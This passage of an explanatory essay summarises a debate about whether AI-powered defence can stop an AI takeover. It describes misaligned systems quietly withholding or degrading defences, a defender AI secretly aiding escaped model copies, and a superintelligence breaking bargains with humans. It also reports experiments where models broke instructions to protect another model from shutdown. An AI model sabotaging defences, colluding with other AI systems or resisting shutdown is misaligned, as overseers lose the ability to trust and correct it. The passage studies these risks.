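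Buterin argued that technology powerful enough for the attack would also be available for defence. If the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, he reasoned, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He preferred making people harder to harm to having a central authority hunt for attackers, since a powerful AI could take over the authority's tools. He also wanted individuals to have AI that ran on their own devices and was loyal to them.

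The AI researcher Abram Demski objected that all the best AI systems in the scenario belong to one coalition, and that the defences would have to come from those systems. If a defence would hinder a takeover, the systems could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. More competition between developers might not help, because even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data.

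Kokotajlo added that a trustworthy system six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected that making a system trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI-enabled coups, thought six months would matter much less, because building the physical equipment for a takeover would take years. The two were assuming different kinds of attack. A six-month lead could decide a contest over computer networks, but defenders would have time to catch up if the attacker first had to build factories.

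They also disagreed about whether people would notice sabotage. Davidson suggested asking the AI system for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence that the system was holding back, and its developer could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that such evidence would never settle the matter. The system could fund many impressive projects and leave out the few that mattered, and people would disagree about whether the omission was sinister. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, thought pressure from a whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff were united in distrusting the system, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees below them.

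That part of the argument, which began with air filters, ultimately depended on whether the people in charge would act on ambiguous evidence. Defenders can have the tools to protect themselves and still not use them in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, raised a related doubt when he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

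A commenter in the same discussion suggested that if every strong system were misaligned, one of them might still help people against the others in return for a large share of the world's resources. Another, Thane Ruthenis, answered that people could not enforce such a deal, and that a superintelligence would break it as soon as they were no longer useful. Hitler did much the same to Hugenberg, breaking their bargain over the cabinet once he no longer needed him.

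Buterin's case depends on at least one AI system being nearly as strong as the attackers and really working for the defenders, while his critics' case depends on no such system existing in time. The table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If trustworthy AI raised the chance of finding escaped copies from 0.2 to 0.6, restrainers would have about the same overall chance as they had against Hitler, 0.19. If the defenders' AI secretly helped the copies and lowered the chance of noticing them from 0.7 to 0.2, the overall chance would be about 0.02.

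By December 2026 there was evidence for both premises. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test every time it saw a teammate exploit one, as a loyal defender should. In other experiments, models from several companies broke their instructions to protect another model from shutdown. Developers were already relying on their own systems before the question was settled. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic scanned for similar cases and left the review of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts to Claude.
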